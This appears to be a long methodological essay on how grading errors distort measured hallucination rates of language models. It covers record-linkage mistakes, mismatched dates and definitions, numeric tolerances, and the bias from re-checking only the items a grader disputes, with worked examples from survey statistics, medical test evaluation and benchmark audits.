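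In some studies, false and missed links offset each other. In *The Effect of Record Linkage Errors on Statistical Inference*, Krewski, Wang and colleagues (2001) examined health studies that count a link to a death register as a death. False links raise the number of deaths and missed links lower it, so the bias disappears when the two are equally common, although both still add random variation. A count of invented citations is similar, since a false link makes an invented paper look real. Birth dates lack this balance because neither kind of error reliably lowers the rate.

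*Longitudinal linkage of administrative data* (Blackwell and Rogers, 2021), a paper from the UK's Office for National Statistics, treats the balance between false links and missed links as a design choice that depends on what users need. For most factuality tests, a false link is probably worse. A missed link leaves a claim undecided, and the tester can look up a sample of such claims, but a false link can get a true claim marked as wrong, which looks just like a hallucination in the results. This favours a strict threshold, up to the point where raising it stops removing false links.

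### Survey answers checked against the wrong file

Survey researchers ran into this problem when they checked people's answers against official files. In *The Effect of Mismatching on the Measurement of Response Errors* (1965), Neter, Maynes and Ramanathan showed that linking answers to the wrong records distorts the apparent size of people's mistakes. Their model, as Scheuren and Winkler describe it, assumes that everyone in the survey has a record in the file. A matching program links each person to the correct record with probability p and to each of the other N−1 records with probability q, so that p + (N−1)q = 1.

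Under these assumptions, the linked values have the same expected mean and variance as the correct ones, so a researcher who looks only at totals and averages will notice nothing. The damage appears when the researcher compares the values person by person. For example, suppose that earnings have a standard deviation of $20,000 and that people misreport their own by $2,000, measured as the square root of the average squared error. An answer and a randomly chosen person's record differ by about $28,400 on the same measure. With 3% false links, the apparent misreporting is

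√(0.97 × 2,000² + 0.03 × 28,400²) ≈ $5,300

A few false links make people look more than two and a half times as inaccurate as they are. They also weaken the relationship between the answers and the file. If a share m of the pairs is wrongly linked, a true regression slope of β becomes about (1−m)β, because the answers and records in those pairs are unrelated. With m at 0.03, a slope of 1 becomes 0.97, and it looks as if high earners understate their income and low earners overstate it. An analyst who knows m can correct the slope by dividing it by 1−m.

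Scheuren and Winkler doubted that a matching program would ever be equally likely to pick any of the wrong records, because a program that compares names and addresses is much more likely to pick a similar record than a random one. They therefore gave each pair its own probability of being a true link, kept the two best candidates for every record, and treated the second-best as the likely wrong one. In their simulations, this adjustment was unnecessary when the matching information was good and worked well when it was mediocre. When the information was poor, the adjustment worked only with the true probabilities, which nobody knows in practice.

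Lahiri and Larsen gave the approach a full theory in 2005 and extended it to analyses with more variables. Winkler reports that their estimates were better than Scheuren and Winkler's when the true probabilities were available for every pair, but that nobody could estimate those probabilities accurately enough without training data. He also shows how ordinary error rates can damage data made up of categories instead of amounts. In a file of 55,926 people, false links at an overall rate of 8–10% created combinations of characteristics that were absent from the true data. He judged that a published correction would help about as much as lowering the error rate from 8% to 6%, which was still too high for a valid analysis.

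Analysts often receive a file that somebody else has already linked. *A general framework for regression with mismatched data based on mixture modelling* (Slawski, West and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a survey of older Americans in which another team linked answers about living in a nursing home to Medicare bills. The paper's method treats the file as a mixture of correct and random pairs and can estimate the share of each. It assumes that false links are unrelated to the variables in the analysis. *Relaxing the Assumption of Strongly Non-Informative Linkage Error in Secondary Regression Analysis* (Bukke and Slawski, 2025) partly relaxes this assumption by letting the chance of a false link depend on variables such as age, which the linking program may have used and the analyst may also want to study. This method still assumes that missed links don't distort the results.

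A grading program can miss hallucinations if it uses the value being tested to choose the matching record. Suppose a model gives the wrong birth year for John Smith, and the program uses birth years to choose between records for people with that name. The program may reject the right record and leave the claim undecided, or it may choose another John Smith who was born in that year and pass the claim. It should therefore ignore the value being tested when choosing a record and use all the other information.

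### False links in a current system

GPTKB 2.0 reports a manual check of its program's decisions. When the program attached a mention to an entry with the same name, 2 of 100 decisions were wrong. When it attached a mention to an entry with a different name, treating the new name as an alias, 9 of 100 were wrong. The paper also reports a check for missed links. All 100 pairs of entries that shared a name were different entities, but 5 of 100 randomly chosen entities had a duplicate among the 20 entries with the most similar names. The true share may be higher, because this search would have missed a duplicate with a very different name.

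For birth dates with h at 4%, the 2% false-link share for same-name links gives a measured rate of 5.9%, and the 9% share for aliases gives 12.6%. These figures are rough because the 95% Wilson intervals for the two shares run from 0.6% to 7.0% and from 4.8% to 16.2%, respectively. The alias figure is more worrying for tests of free text, where models use nicknames, translations and several spellings of foreign names.

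A grader that links to Wikidata could do better than GPTKB 2.0's program because it may have a whole paragraph as context, whereas the program usually had a single statement. But it could do worse because Wikidata is much larger than GPTKB 2.0, which has only 1.6 million entities, and must include far more namesakes. The choice of language model also matters. In a preliminary test with 50 entities that had no entry yet, GPT-5 Mini, which the makers went on to use, made one mistake and the cheaper GPT-5 Nano made ten.

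Matching on exact names alone is much worse. A version of the database built that way listed 365 members of the eurozone. GPTKB 2.0 lists 30, and the real number is 21.

### Checking the links

The simplest safeguard is to use identifiers wherever they exist, such as a book's ISBN or the Wikidata number of the entity in a question. *The Illusion of an Automated German Census* (2026) simulated the linking of population registers for the census planned for 2031, and found that how many records contained a unique identifier was one of the most important predictors of linkage quality. False links were rare even in the worst case, but with only the core identifying details and the highest error rate, the program missed 731,874 links even in the best-case registers. If the model supplies an identifier, a tester should check that it belongs to the entity in the text, because the model may have made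 it up.

A program can also look for impossible combinations. If the text says that John Smith exhibited in 1960 and the linked record gives his death as 1890, the link is probably wrong. But the link could be right and the exhibition invented, so a person should review such cases. Discarding them automatically would remove some of the hallucinations the test is meant to count.

Many false links produce no contradiction, so people have to check a random sample by hand to find them. *Designing Ambiguity-Aware Clerical Review* (2026) calls this kind of review the de facto stand-in for a gold standard, and proposes dividing the pairs into strata so that reviewers can spend most of their time where errors matter most. The sample should cover every method the program uses to make links. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), a collection of aviation accident records from several countries,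 reports a check of 200 pairs, all of which the program had joined by score. It gives no error rate for another 7,171 accidents whose records the program had joined on a shared registration key alone, and says that nobody measured missed links. To find missed links, reviewers have to search the database for a sample of the claims the program left unlinked.

Checking a few hundred links may not be enough to estimate m precisely. Suppose reviewers check 200 and find 6 false ones. The estimate of m is 3%, with a Wilson interval from 1.4% to 6.4%. If the measured rate for birth dates is 6.9%, the formula gives an h anywhere from 0.5% to 5.6%, a range that includes both excellent and mediocre models.

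Robach and colleagues offer two ways to estimate the share of false links without checking them by hand, one based on the program's own scores and one on synthetic data. A tester could similarly run a few hundred invented people through the linking program. Any link it makes for them is false. This shows how the program behaves when the right record doesn't exist, but not how often it confuses two real people.

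Testers should also compare the rate of false links across groups of names, because an acceptable average can hide large differences. *Causal Secondary Analysis of Linked Data in the Presence of Mismatch Error* (2025) includes a simulation in which the chance of a false link varies with age, sex and race. Suppose that 1% of the links are false for people with rare names and 8% for people with common ones. If the model is wrong about 4% of birth dates in both groups, its measured error rates will be 5.0% and 11.7%. A reader might conclude that the model is much less accurate about people called Kim or Nguyen, when the gap arises because the linking program is worse at telling them apart.

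Missed links can distort comparisons in the opposite direction. *Analyzing Linked Data Sets* (Fox, 2014) describes Canadian studies that trace deaths partly through tax files. Psychiatric patients are more likely to die and also less likely to file a tax return, so the studies underestimate their mortality. People whose names have several spellings in the Latin alphabet may cause a similar problem, because they are harder to link and models are probably less accurate about them. If the program links 95% of the claims about people with English names but only 70% of those about people with Arabic names, dropping the unlinked claims could make the model look more accurate than it is. Reviewers can find out how much of the gap comes from spelling by searching for the unlinked people under other versions of their names.

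## Answers that are right under another date, definition or precision

Even when a grading program finds the right record, it can mark a true claim false because the record and the claim are about slightly different things. For example, Zohran Mamdani succeeded Eric Adams as mayor of New York on 1 January 2026. If a tester grades against a copy of Wikidata from December 2025, a model that correctly names Mamdani will appear to hallucinate. The database doesn't need correcting, but the tester has to ask a more exact question or read more of the record.

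### Which date the answer is for

Wikidata can store the information needed to settle most questions of timing. Every statement has a rank, and editors can add qualifiers, which are extra fields such as a start date. In Wikimedia's description of Wikidata's data format, the example entry for New York lists one mayor from 1 January 2002 to 31 December 2013 and his successor, ranked "preferred", from 1 January 2014. Wikidata's *Help:Ranking* recommends that rank for the current mayor of any city. Former mayors keep the default rank, "normal", rather than "deprecated", because their entries are correct for their time.

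A simple query returns only the preferred values, or all the normal ones if no value is preferred. The result depends on how carefully editors maintain the ranks. If nobody moves the preferred rank to the new mayor after an election, the query returns only the old one. If no mayor was ever marked as preferred, the query returns the whole list, and a program that accepts any match will mark an answer correct even if it names a mayor from a century ago.

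The tester can avoid both problems by putting a date in the question, such as "Who was mayor of New York on 1 July 2025?", and querying the database for the person whose term includes that date. To compare what models know, the tester should choose a date before the earliest of their training cutoffs. To check whether a model is up to date, the tester should use the date of the test and an equally current copy of the database.

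Many older tests have no such date. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, picked out the time-sensitive questions from five popular question sets and searched online for the current answers. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the reference answers to these questions were out of date. One set from 2023 still listed China as the most populous country, although India has overtaken it. GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, was marked wrong for giving the current answer on 17% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions, depending on the set.

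Some of these figures are probably too high. Reviewers found that the search program had reported its evidence accurately in only 89.5% of the cases they checked. The 64% figure comes from BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. Random answers would disagree with the key only about half the time, so changes in the world are unlikely to explain a figure that high.

Newer tests include dates from the start. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,511 questions using lists of heads of government, coaches, chairs and owners from a Wikidata copy dated 27 April 2026. Each question asked about a particular year, and they left out years in which the holder changed partway through. The lists also let them separate outdated answers from apparent inventions. Asked who coaches Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, Llama 2 named Tuchel, a former coach. For the Croatian club NK Lokomotiva,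 it named Bilić, who is not in the club's list. The distinction is useful because newer training data might fix the first error but not the second. However, it is only as reliable as the lists, and a small football club's list could easily lack a caretaker coach.

A model can also give the right name with the wrong dates. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs*, asked eight models about current facts and the dates relevant to their answers. On questions drawn from Wikipedia, the models gave the right answer 56.9% of the time on average, but gave both the right answer and the right dates only 35.2% of the time. In one case, a model named the Swedish monarch correctly but gave a false start date for his reign. Grading errors may account for part of the 21.7-point gap, because the language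 model that checked the dates was accurate in 91.1% of the cases the researchers inspected.

Statisticians call the date or period that a figure describes its reference period, and a mismatch between periods produces reference period error. When figures are revised, the publication date matters too. *OfficeQA Pro* (Databricks AI Research, 2026), a test based on almost a century of US Treasury Bulletins, warns that later issues often revise published statistics. If one issue puts a month's spending at $540 million and a later one at $552 million, a question that specifies only the month could be answered with either figure. The question has to ask for the first estimate or for the latest revision available on a given day.

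### What the number counts

The municipality of Paris has about 2 million inhabitants, while its urban area has almost 11 million. Either can be a correct answer to "What is the population of Paris?", but a grading program that has only one figure will mark the other wrong. Statistics NZ's terms for this mismatch are validity error if it arose when editors recorded the figure, and relevance error if it arose when the tester reused it.

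Wikidata qualifiers can specify the definition behind a value. *Understanding Wikidata Qualifiers* (Falquet and Aljalbout, 2026) gives the example of Řepka, which had 13 houses in 1980. The "criterion used" qualifier specifies that this figure covers only permanently inhabited houses. A river can have several lengths, one for each method of measurement, and editors should give the preferred rank to the length from the most common or most scientifically valid method. A simple query then returns that length without the method or the alternatives.

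Falquet and Aljalbout found that only about 20% of Wikidata's 1.6 billion statements had at least one qualifier in January 2025, and that fewer than a tenth of qualifier uses restricted the time, place or part to which a statement applied. Many statements don't need such a restriction, but some clearly do. For example, the entry for the Aletsch Glacier gives its thickness as 900 metres with no date, although a glacier's thickness changes over time.

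The tester can store several accepted values, each with its own definition and date. The grading program should then accept 11 million, the figure for the urban area, when an answer gives it as the population of Paris without further detail, but reject it when the answer gives it as the population of the municipality. Without the definitions and dates, adding accepted values lets more false claims through.

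Stating the definition in the question is better still. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) tested models on calculations that hospital physicists do, such as working out radiation doses. The grader rejected nine answers from the four best models. Four of those answers followed an official report on radiation shielding where the questions misstated the report or left a factor open. Another answer assumed a reference temperature of 20 °C, as one international code does, but this was a real error because the question named a protocol that uses 22 °C.

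### Disagreements over meaning

In *A Benchmark for the Detection of Metalinguistic Disagreements*, Allen and Groth (2025) tried to estimate how often models and Wikidata disagree about the meaning of words rather than about facts. They sampled 250 Wikidata facts and gave each to nine models, along with the summary of a related Wikipedia article. The models had to decide whether the fact was true and explain why. GPT-4o then judged whether each explanation showed a disagreement over meaning.

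| | Facts rejected | Disagreement over meaning, as a share of all facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 4.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.8% | 6.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 50.4% | 26.4% |
| Average of nine models | 24.6% | 9.7% |

On these figures, about 40% of the rejections were disagreements about meaning. For example, Claude 3 Haiku denied that Mary II "followed" James II of England, on the grounds that she had replaced him after his removal in 1688. It also denied that chocolate is "made from" sugar, on the grounds that sugar is not a primary ingredient.

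Nobody checked GPT-4o's judgements by hand, and Allen and Groth acknowledge that some of the cases may be other kinds of error. Their two examples are debatable. A monarch who replaces another also follows him, so the first could simply be bad reasoning. In the second, the model's explanation also cited missing evidence, since the article did not mention sugar as a material. The results for Mistral 7B are also suspicious, because it rejected the most facts and had by far the most disagreements over meaning. All nine models were given the same facts, so ambiguous wording in Wikidata can't explain the difference by itself.

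A moderate classifier error rate would change the result a lot. If GPT-4o mislabelled a fifth of the other rejections as disagreements over meaning and missed no real ones, the true share would be 24% of rejections, or 6% of all cases. The study ran in July 2024, and a current model might well be a better judge, but a tester would still need people to check a sample of both flagged and unflagged cases. Until that check is done, the classifier is best used to choose which disagreements to review, because if it automatically excused every rejection it flagged, a model could improve its score by quibbling about words.

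### Years, days and missing precision

If a record gives only 1931 as a year of birth and a model answers 14 March 1931, the record can confirm the year but not the day or month, so the grading program should compare only the years and treat the rest as undecided. If the record has the full date and the model gives only the correct year, the answer is true but less informative, and the tester has to decide whether the question required the full date.

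A program that ignores the recorded precision can misread decades as well as years. When a source says "1620s", Wikidata's *Help:Dates* tells editors to enter a year such as 1625 and set the precision to "decade". A program that reads only the year will reject an answer of 1622. Years BC can also cause errors, because the query service counts 1 BC as year 0 and so returns 458 BC as −0457. In Wikidata's data files, a date known only to the year 1952 has zeros for the month and day, and Wikimedia warns that some software may turn it into 31 December 1951.

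Sometimes a database records a date too precisely. In February 2022, Wikidata had about 22,200 birth dates on 1 January that editors had not deprecated, compared with 11,000 on 2 January. Some people's official papers give 1 January because nobody knew the real day, but other dates were bare years that an import had turned into full dates. If most days resemble 2 January, the surplus is about 0.3% of all full birth dates. A tester could leave out every 1 January birthday and lose few dates.

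Many benchmarks reduce a record to one value, which discards all this information. The table shows true claims that a program would then reject.

| Full record | Value kept | True claim rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Peoria had 190,985 inhabitants on 1 April 2020 | 190,985 | The population in another year |
| Řepka had 13 permanently inhabited houses in 1980 | 13 | The number of all houses, if some stood empty |
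| A person was born in the 1620s | 1625 | Born in 1622 |
| A substance boils at a given temperature under a given pressure | The temperature | The boiling point at another pressure |

### Setting a tolerance

People often round numbers, so a program that requires an exact match will reject many acceptable answers. Suppose a model gives the populations of 1,000 towns, with the year and definition fixed, and 880 of its answers are exact or reasonably rounded. The other 120 are false, including some figures from an earlier census that the model presents as current.

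| Distance from the recorded value | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 600 | 0 |
| 0.1% to 2% | 250 | 10 |
| 2% to 10% | 30 | 50 |
| Over 10% | 0 | 60 |

The true hallucination rate is 12%, but the measured rate depends on the tolerance.

| Tolerance | False alarms | Missed errors | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 280 | 0 | 40% |
| 2% | 30 | 10 | 14% |
| 10% | 0 | 60 | 6% |

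The narrowest tolerance counts every rounded figure as a hallucination, while the widest misses half of the real errors. The best tolerance depends on the property. A percentage tolerance doesn't suit years, since 1% of 1932 is about 19 years, and a date of birth normally needs no tolerance beyond its recorded precision. Some numbers in Wikidata have upper and lower bounds that a tester could use, but the bounds are optional.

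Many tests nevertheless apply one tolerance to everything. *ChartAgent* (2025) allows 5%, the usual margin for questions about charts, and reports higher accuracy when the tolerance is wider. *NuclearQAv2* (2026), a test on nuclear science, allows 15% for every numerical answer. Whatever the tolerance, its printed code marks a correct answer of zero as wrong, because it divides by zero and counts the resulting error as a failure. The code also appears to cut off the model's answer at the first full stop, which would turn 2.9 into 2. Haas and colleagues, by contrast, wrote an accepted range into the reference answer for each numerical question.

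Nusrat derived the tolerances in MedPhysBench from the calculations themselves:

1. For each type and level of calculation, a program took 300 questions and changed the decimal inputs at random by up to 0.05%, 20 times per question.
2. It recorded the largest change in each answer and took the value that 99% of the questions did not exceed.
3. It added the effect of rounding the final answer.
4. It chose the smallest of five standard tolerances, from 0.2% to 5%, that covered the total.

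The tolerance was 1% for most calculations, though Nusrat widened one to 2% to allow for rounding in intermediate steps. Claude Sonnet 5.5 left out a necessary correction for distance in 19 of 20 calculations of one kind, which made those answers 3.0% to 6.5% too high. The grader rejected all 19, but a 15% tolerance would have passed them.

Nusrat also measured which mistakes the chosen tolerances would hide. The program introduced 97 typical mistakes, some at several levels of difficulty, for a total of 180 combinations. When a mistake typically changed the answer by at least twice the tolerance, the grader caught it in 71% to 100% of trials. When the typical change was smaller than the tolerance, the grader caught the mistake in at most 48% of trials, and it never caught the omission of two small corrections in the most detailed beam calibrations.

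A tester can run the same check on a database of facts. For town populations, the tester could replace each correct figure with the one from the previous census, or with the figure for the urban area, and count how many of these substitutes fall within the tolerance.

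## Re-checking disputed items without biasing the rate

When a grading program marks a model wrong for disagreeing with the reference database, careful testers look the fact up again and clear the model if it was right. This finds reference errors with little effort, but it is a poor way to correct the hallucination rate. It removes false alarms but misses cases where the model repeats a false value from the database, because there the two agree and nothing gets re-checked.

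Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 100 of them disagree with the reference. Reviewers look up all 100 and find that the reference was wrong and the model right in 40 cases. They then check a random sample of the 900 answers that agree with the reference and find that 1% of the sample is false.

| Step | Answers counted as false | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grade against the reference | 100 | 10% |
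| Re-check the disagreements | 60 | 6% |
| Add 1% of the 900 agreements | 69 | 6.9% |

The nine extra errors are 13% of the model's false answers. A tester who stopped at the second step would have missed them, no matter how good the reviewers were.

The fall from 10% to 6% also doesn't prove that the reviewers judged well, because a re-check of this kind can only lower the rate or leave it unchanged. Deciding each disagreement by coin toss would have cleared about 50 answers and lowered the rate to 5%.

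### When the repair makes the rate less accurate

False alarms and shared errors partly offset each other, so removing only the false alarms can leave the rate further from the truth. Before any re-check, the measured rate is off by e(1−s−u), where e is the share of claims with a false reference value, and s and u are the shares of those on which the model repeats that value or is wrong in any way. A perfect re-check of the disagreements removes every false alarm and leaves every shared error:

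Bias after re-checking = −es

If e is 5% and s and u are both 50%, the original rate is exactly right and the "corrected" one is 2.5 points too low. The re-check makes the rate less accurate whenever 2s + u is greater than 1, unless u is 1, because then there are no false alarms to remove. A model could plausibly meet that condition. The ordinary reward models that Land and Bikel tested agreed with apparently wrong answers 38% of the time. Since u can't be smaller than s, 2s + u would be at least 1.14 for a model that copied factual errors at that rate.

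Re-checking can still improve a ranking. In the earlier example, copying put the worse model, B, ahead of A. Clearing the false alarms would correct the order, with error rates of 3.8% for A and 5.7% for B. B's rate would still be 4 points too low because its 400 shared errors would remain uncounted.

### Survey answers checked in one direction

Survey researchers faced this problem when they compared people's answers with official records. In a US Census Bureau paper, *Using Administrative Record Data to Evaluate the Quality of Survey Estimates*, Moore and Marquis (1988) warn against checking in only one direction. In one of their examples, researchers ask people whether they have a library card and look up only those who say yes. This catches people who wrongly claim a card but misses cardholders who say no. A researcher who instead surveys a list of patients with a known illness catches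 only failures to report it.

For a yes/no question, the study design can determine whether people appear to over-report or under-report before anyone collects an answer. Re-checking only the claims marked false is like checking only the "yes" answers about library cards against the library's records. The grader's "false" corresponds to the "yes", and the reviewer's finding corresponds to the library's record.

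Marquis (1978), in *Inferring health interview response bias from imperfect record checks*, had made the same point using hospital stays. He re-examined published comparisons of people's answers with hospital records, including the evidence that people forget older stays and report less accurately for relatives than for themselves, and concluded that both effects might be small or nonexistent. He also found a case where a common modification of the one-directional design did not remove its bias.

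A later study of doctor visits shows how much results can differ between designs. Edwards, Winn and Collins (1996), in *Evaluation of 2-week Doctor Visit Reporting in the National Health Interview Survey*, compared interviews with medical records in both directions among members of a health plan in the Washington area. About 78% of the people with a recent visit on record reported one, so a check that started from the records would have suggested that about 22% of patients leave out their visits. About 80% of the people who reported a visit had one on record, so a check that started from the interviews would have suggested that about 20% of the people reporting visits hadn't made any. The two errors nearly cancelled, and the interviews and the records gave almost the same number of people with visits.

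One-directional checks can even get the sign wrong. Marquis and Moore (1990), in *SIPP Record Check Results*, compared the answers of about 7,550 people with Social Security files. In an average month, 94 people wrongly reported a benefit and 79 wrongly left one out, so the survey's count of recipients was about 1% too high. A check of the roughly 1,500 true recipients alone would have found only the 79 omissions and put the count about 5% too low. (Some of these errors may come from the matching, since Marquis and Moore were unsure of 109 of their links to Social Security records.)

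### Discrepant analysis in medical testing

Laboratories have used the same shortcut, called discrepant analysis, to evaluate new medical tests. They compare the new test with an established one and send only the samples on which the two disagree to a third test, called the resolver. If both tests make the same mistake, the sample never reaches the resolver, so re-checking can only raise the new test's apparent accuracy or leave it unchanged.

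The systematic review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* notes that statisticians typically advise against the method because its estimates are biased. The US Food and Drug Administration agrees. Its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests*, announced in March 2007, has a chapter on inappropriate practices and a worked example of the problems with this one.

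Evaluations of medical tests still re-check disputed results. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* reports an investigation of 62 discrepant results. Although 34 could not be resolved, the test's agreement with positive reference results improved to 95.3%. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* keeps the original comparison as its main result and describes the investigation separately. A factuality test could do the same, so that readers see the rate before and after the re-check.

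In 1998 Meier suggested repairing the design by sending the resolver a random sample of the results on which the two tests agree, as well as all the discrepancies. *Some issues in resolution using an imperfect gold standard* gives a method for estimating sensitivity and specificity from such data. The sample of 900 agreeing answers in the first example serves the same purpose in estimating a hallucination rate.

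### From 4,326 questions to 1,000

SimpleQA Verified, which Google researchers published in September 2025, is probably the best-documented revision of a factuality test. Haas and colleagues started from SimpleQA, a set of short questions that OpenAI released in late 2024, and tracked Gemini 2.5 Pro's score at each stage of the clean-up.

| Stage | Questions left | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
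| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Remove questions with similar meanings | 2,871 | 54.4 |
| Remove questions with similar wording | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Remove sources whose publishers restrict AI developers' use | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Resolve conflicting sources, non-numeric answers | 1,117 | 56.1 |
| Resolve conflicting sources, numeric answers | 1,073 | 56.5 |
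| Accept a range for numeric answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Remove the easiest questions | 1,000 | 55.6 |

The researchers made most of the cuts for reasons unrelated to wrong answers. For example, they wanted more variety, and the original set contained 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded.

The researchers checked the reference answers in the two stages that dealt with conflicting sources. They compared the original source pages with what several search-equipped models found. For non-numeric answers, they corrected what they could and removed questions that were ambiguous or had more than one supported answer, 8.3% of the set. For numeric answers, a program looked for sources that differed from the reference by more than 5%, and the researchers removed a further 3.9%.

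The next stage kept every question but loosened the grading of numbers. The old grading instructions required a match to the last significant figure, so a model that gave 8,333 United Nations volunteers instead of 8,282 was marked wrong. The accepted ranges are now usually about 1% either way for medium-sized quantities and 5% for very large ones, while small counts must still match exactly. Gemini's score rose from 56.5 to 58.4, so about 20 answers went from wrong to right.

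Together, the better references and the ranges added 4.4 points, more than the 3.3-point gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 on the finished test. However, GPT-5 would have gained from the same changes.

This was still a search for disagreements. If every source and every search-equipped model repeated the same false date, the researchers would have had no reason to check it.

### What a preference for hard questions does

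Haas and colleagues preferred questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all missed. They applied this preference when they removed questions with the same source, when they removed similar questions, when they balanced the topics, and again at the end. But a model is also counted as missing a question when its answer is right and the reference is false.

Suppose two questions share a source page. One has a false reference value that all three models contradict. The other is sound, and there is a 40% chance that all three models miss it. In 60% of such pairs, only the faulty question counts as hard, so it stays. In the other 40%, both count as hard and the choice is random. The faulty question therefore stays 80% of the time, compared with 50% if the researchers had picked at random.

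The conflict check came after most of this selection and probably caught many of the faulty questions that the selection had favored. The final cut then removed another 73 questions because all three models had answered them correctly. If 20 faulty questions had remained and none were among the 73, their share would have risen only from 1.9% to 2.0%. This order limited the damage, because a team that checked its references first and then selected for difficulty would have no later check to catch the errors that the selection had concentrated.

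The errors most likely to survive both steps are false values that websites repeat but at least one of the three older models did not. A newer model that gives the correct value will lose points. Haas and colleagues reviewed the final set for bad links and for dates that were too precise or not precise enough, regardless of disagreement. To estimate how many false answers remain, someone would have to look up the answers to a random sample of the 1,000 questions, including those that every model answers "correctly".

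### Error rates among flagged items

The share of wrong references among disputed items is easy to mistake for the share in the whole database or test. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity tests with 48,662 questions and ran ten models on them. They flagged 1,140 questions on which most models disagreed with the reference answer. An automated checker with a search tool then examined 998 of these. It confirmed reference errors in 238 of the 998 (23.8%) and rejected 653 flags as false positives, which leaves 107 in neither group.

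Berriche and colleagues state that the 23.8% error rate applies only to the flagged questions. The 238 confirmed errors are 0.5% of all 48,662 questions, which is the minimum error rate for the full set if the checker was right about them. If just 1% of the unflagged questions also had wrong answers, there would be another 475 errors, twice as many as the audit found.

A disagreement needs a diagnosis before anyone attributes it to the model or the reference, because the test itself can cause it. One test stopped recording a model's output at the first line break. Qwen3.6 produced a line break while it was still reasoning, so the program graded an empty answer. Letting the model finish and separating its reasoning from its answer raised its score by 85.9 points. Reviewers would have wasted their time looking up the facts behind those "errors".

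Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, used people for the last step. They collected 1,749 items from 14 tests of fact verifiers, which are models that decide whether a document supports a statement. Their selection had three stages:

1. Four large language models judged every item. At least one of them disagreed with the original label on 40% of the items.
2. Three automated judges assessed the reasoning behind the conflicting verdicts. Only items whose reasoning passed all three went forward, which left 344.
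3. Two people reviewed each of the 344, at about four minutes per item.

The reviewers found 117 wrong labels, 159 ambiguous items and 68 mistakes by the models. They had agreed with each other on only 52.4% of the items in the first round, which suggests that many had no clear answer.

| Audit | Items in all | Items re-checked | Wrong labels | Share of re-checked items | Minimum share of all items |
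|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berriche and colleagues | 48,662 | 998 | 238 | 23.8% | 0.5% |
| Seo and colleagues | 1,749 | 344 | 117 | 34.0% | 6.7% |

The two shares of re-checked items look fairly similar, but they mostly reflect how selective the flagging was. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the items they did not inspect may also contain errors, though their preliminary experiments suggested few such errors.

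### Whose disagreements count

The choice of which models' disagreements to review can also favor some models over others. Suppose the reference is wrong on 50 of 1,000 questions. Two models each answer 40 of the 50 correctly and repeat the reference's false value on the other ten, but those ten are not the same for both models. Reviewers check only the first model's disagreements with the reference and correct the 40 false values they find.

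The first model now has no answers marked false among the 50. The second has 20, of which ten are false answers that contradict the corrected values and ten are true answers that contradict values nobody corrected. Both models were wrong ten times, but after the re-check their measured rates differ by two percentage points.

Something like this may have affected the ranking in *Verifying the Verifiers*. After Seo and colleagues corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous items, MiniCheck, a small model trained for this task, fell from second to fifth of nine. They sensibly left the four models that had raised the disputes out of the ranking. But most of the models ranked against MiniCheck were also large general-purpose models, some from the same companies as those four, and probably disputed many of the same labels. Nobody looked for wrong labels that the large models accepted and MiniCheck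 rejected.

On the ambiguous items, OpenAI's o1 scored 9.4 out of 100, far below chance, while MiniCheck scored 30.9. Seo and colleagues suspect that the original tests differed in how they labelled ambiguous cases. A simpler explanation is that an item could enter this group only if a strong model had contradicted its label, so other strong models were bound to do badly. MiniCheck's fall may well be justified, since the reviewers had good reasons to change the labels they saw, but confirming it would require checking a random sample of the undisputed items.

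### Labels that models can challenge

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) makes re-checking a permanent part of its test, which uses claims from long research reports that AI agents compile from online sources. If a fact-checking model disagrees with the current label, it has to submit evidence. An auditor compares that evidence with the reasons already on file and changes the label if the new evidence is stronger. The model receives its score only after this review.

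To check whether the labels were improving, Huang and colleagues hid claims with known answers among the others. The test set has 143 of these, including 120 in which the researchers had deliberately introduced an error. Specialists working alone, in fields where they had published, judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. After three rounds of auditing the verdicts of AI fact-checkers, their accuracy reached 90.9%.

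The published percentages from the first of these rounds correspond to the following counts.

| Specialist at first | AI fact-checker | Hidden claims | Specialist right after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

The last row contains the shared errors, and the audit corrected none of them. Later rounds used stronger fact-checkers and must have corrected at least three of the 16, since only 13 hidden claims were still wrong at the end. Re-checking disagreements can therefore correct some shared errors if a new checker has evidence the earlier one lacked, but a tester can't know in advance how many.

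The researchers could measure the remaining errors because they scored the hidden claims whether or not anyone had disputed the labels. The 90.9% is not the accuracy of the labels on ordinary claims, because most of the hidden claims contained planted errors, which may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

Huang and colleagues also tried their fact-checker on older tests and re-examined only its disagreements with the labels. Its estimated accuracy rose from 84.6% to 94.7% on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and from 82.0% to 93.0% on another set. These estimates are biased upward because the re-check missed cases where the fact-checker and the label were both wrong. If 3% of the SciFact verdicts that matched the labels were such shared errors, the accuracy would be about 92% instead of 94.7%. Many of the old labels probably were wrong or unclear, but the gains don't show that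 the fact-checker is nearly error-free.

A test with changing labels also needs version numbers, since scores from different versions aren't comparable. DeepFact ties each result to a version. Its makers plan a new specialist review whenever accumulated changes exceed 5% of the labels, because repeated challenges could gradually fit the test to the tendencies of the models that make them.

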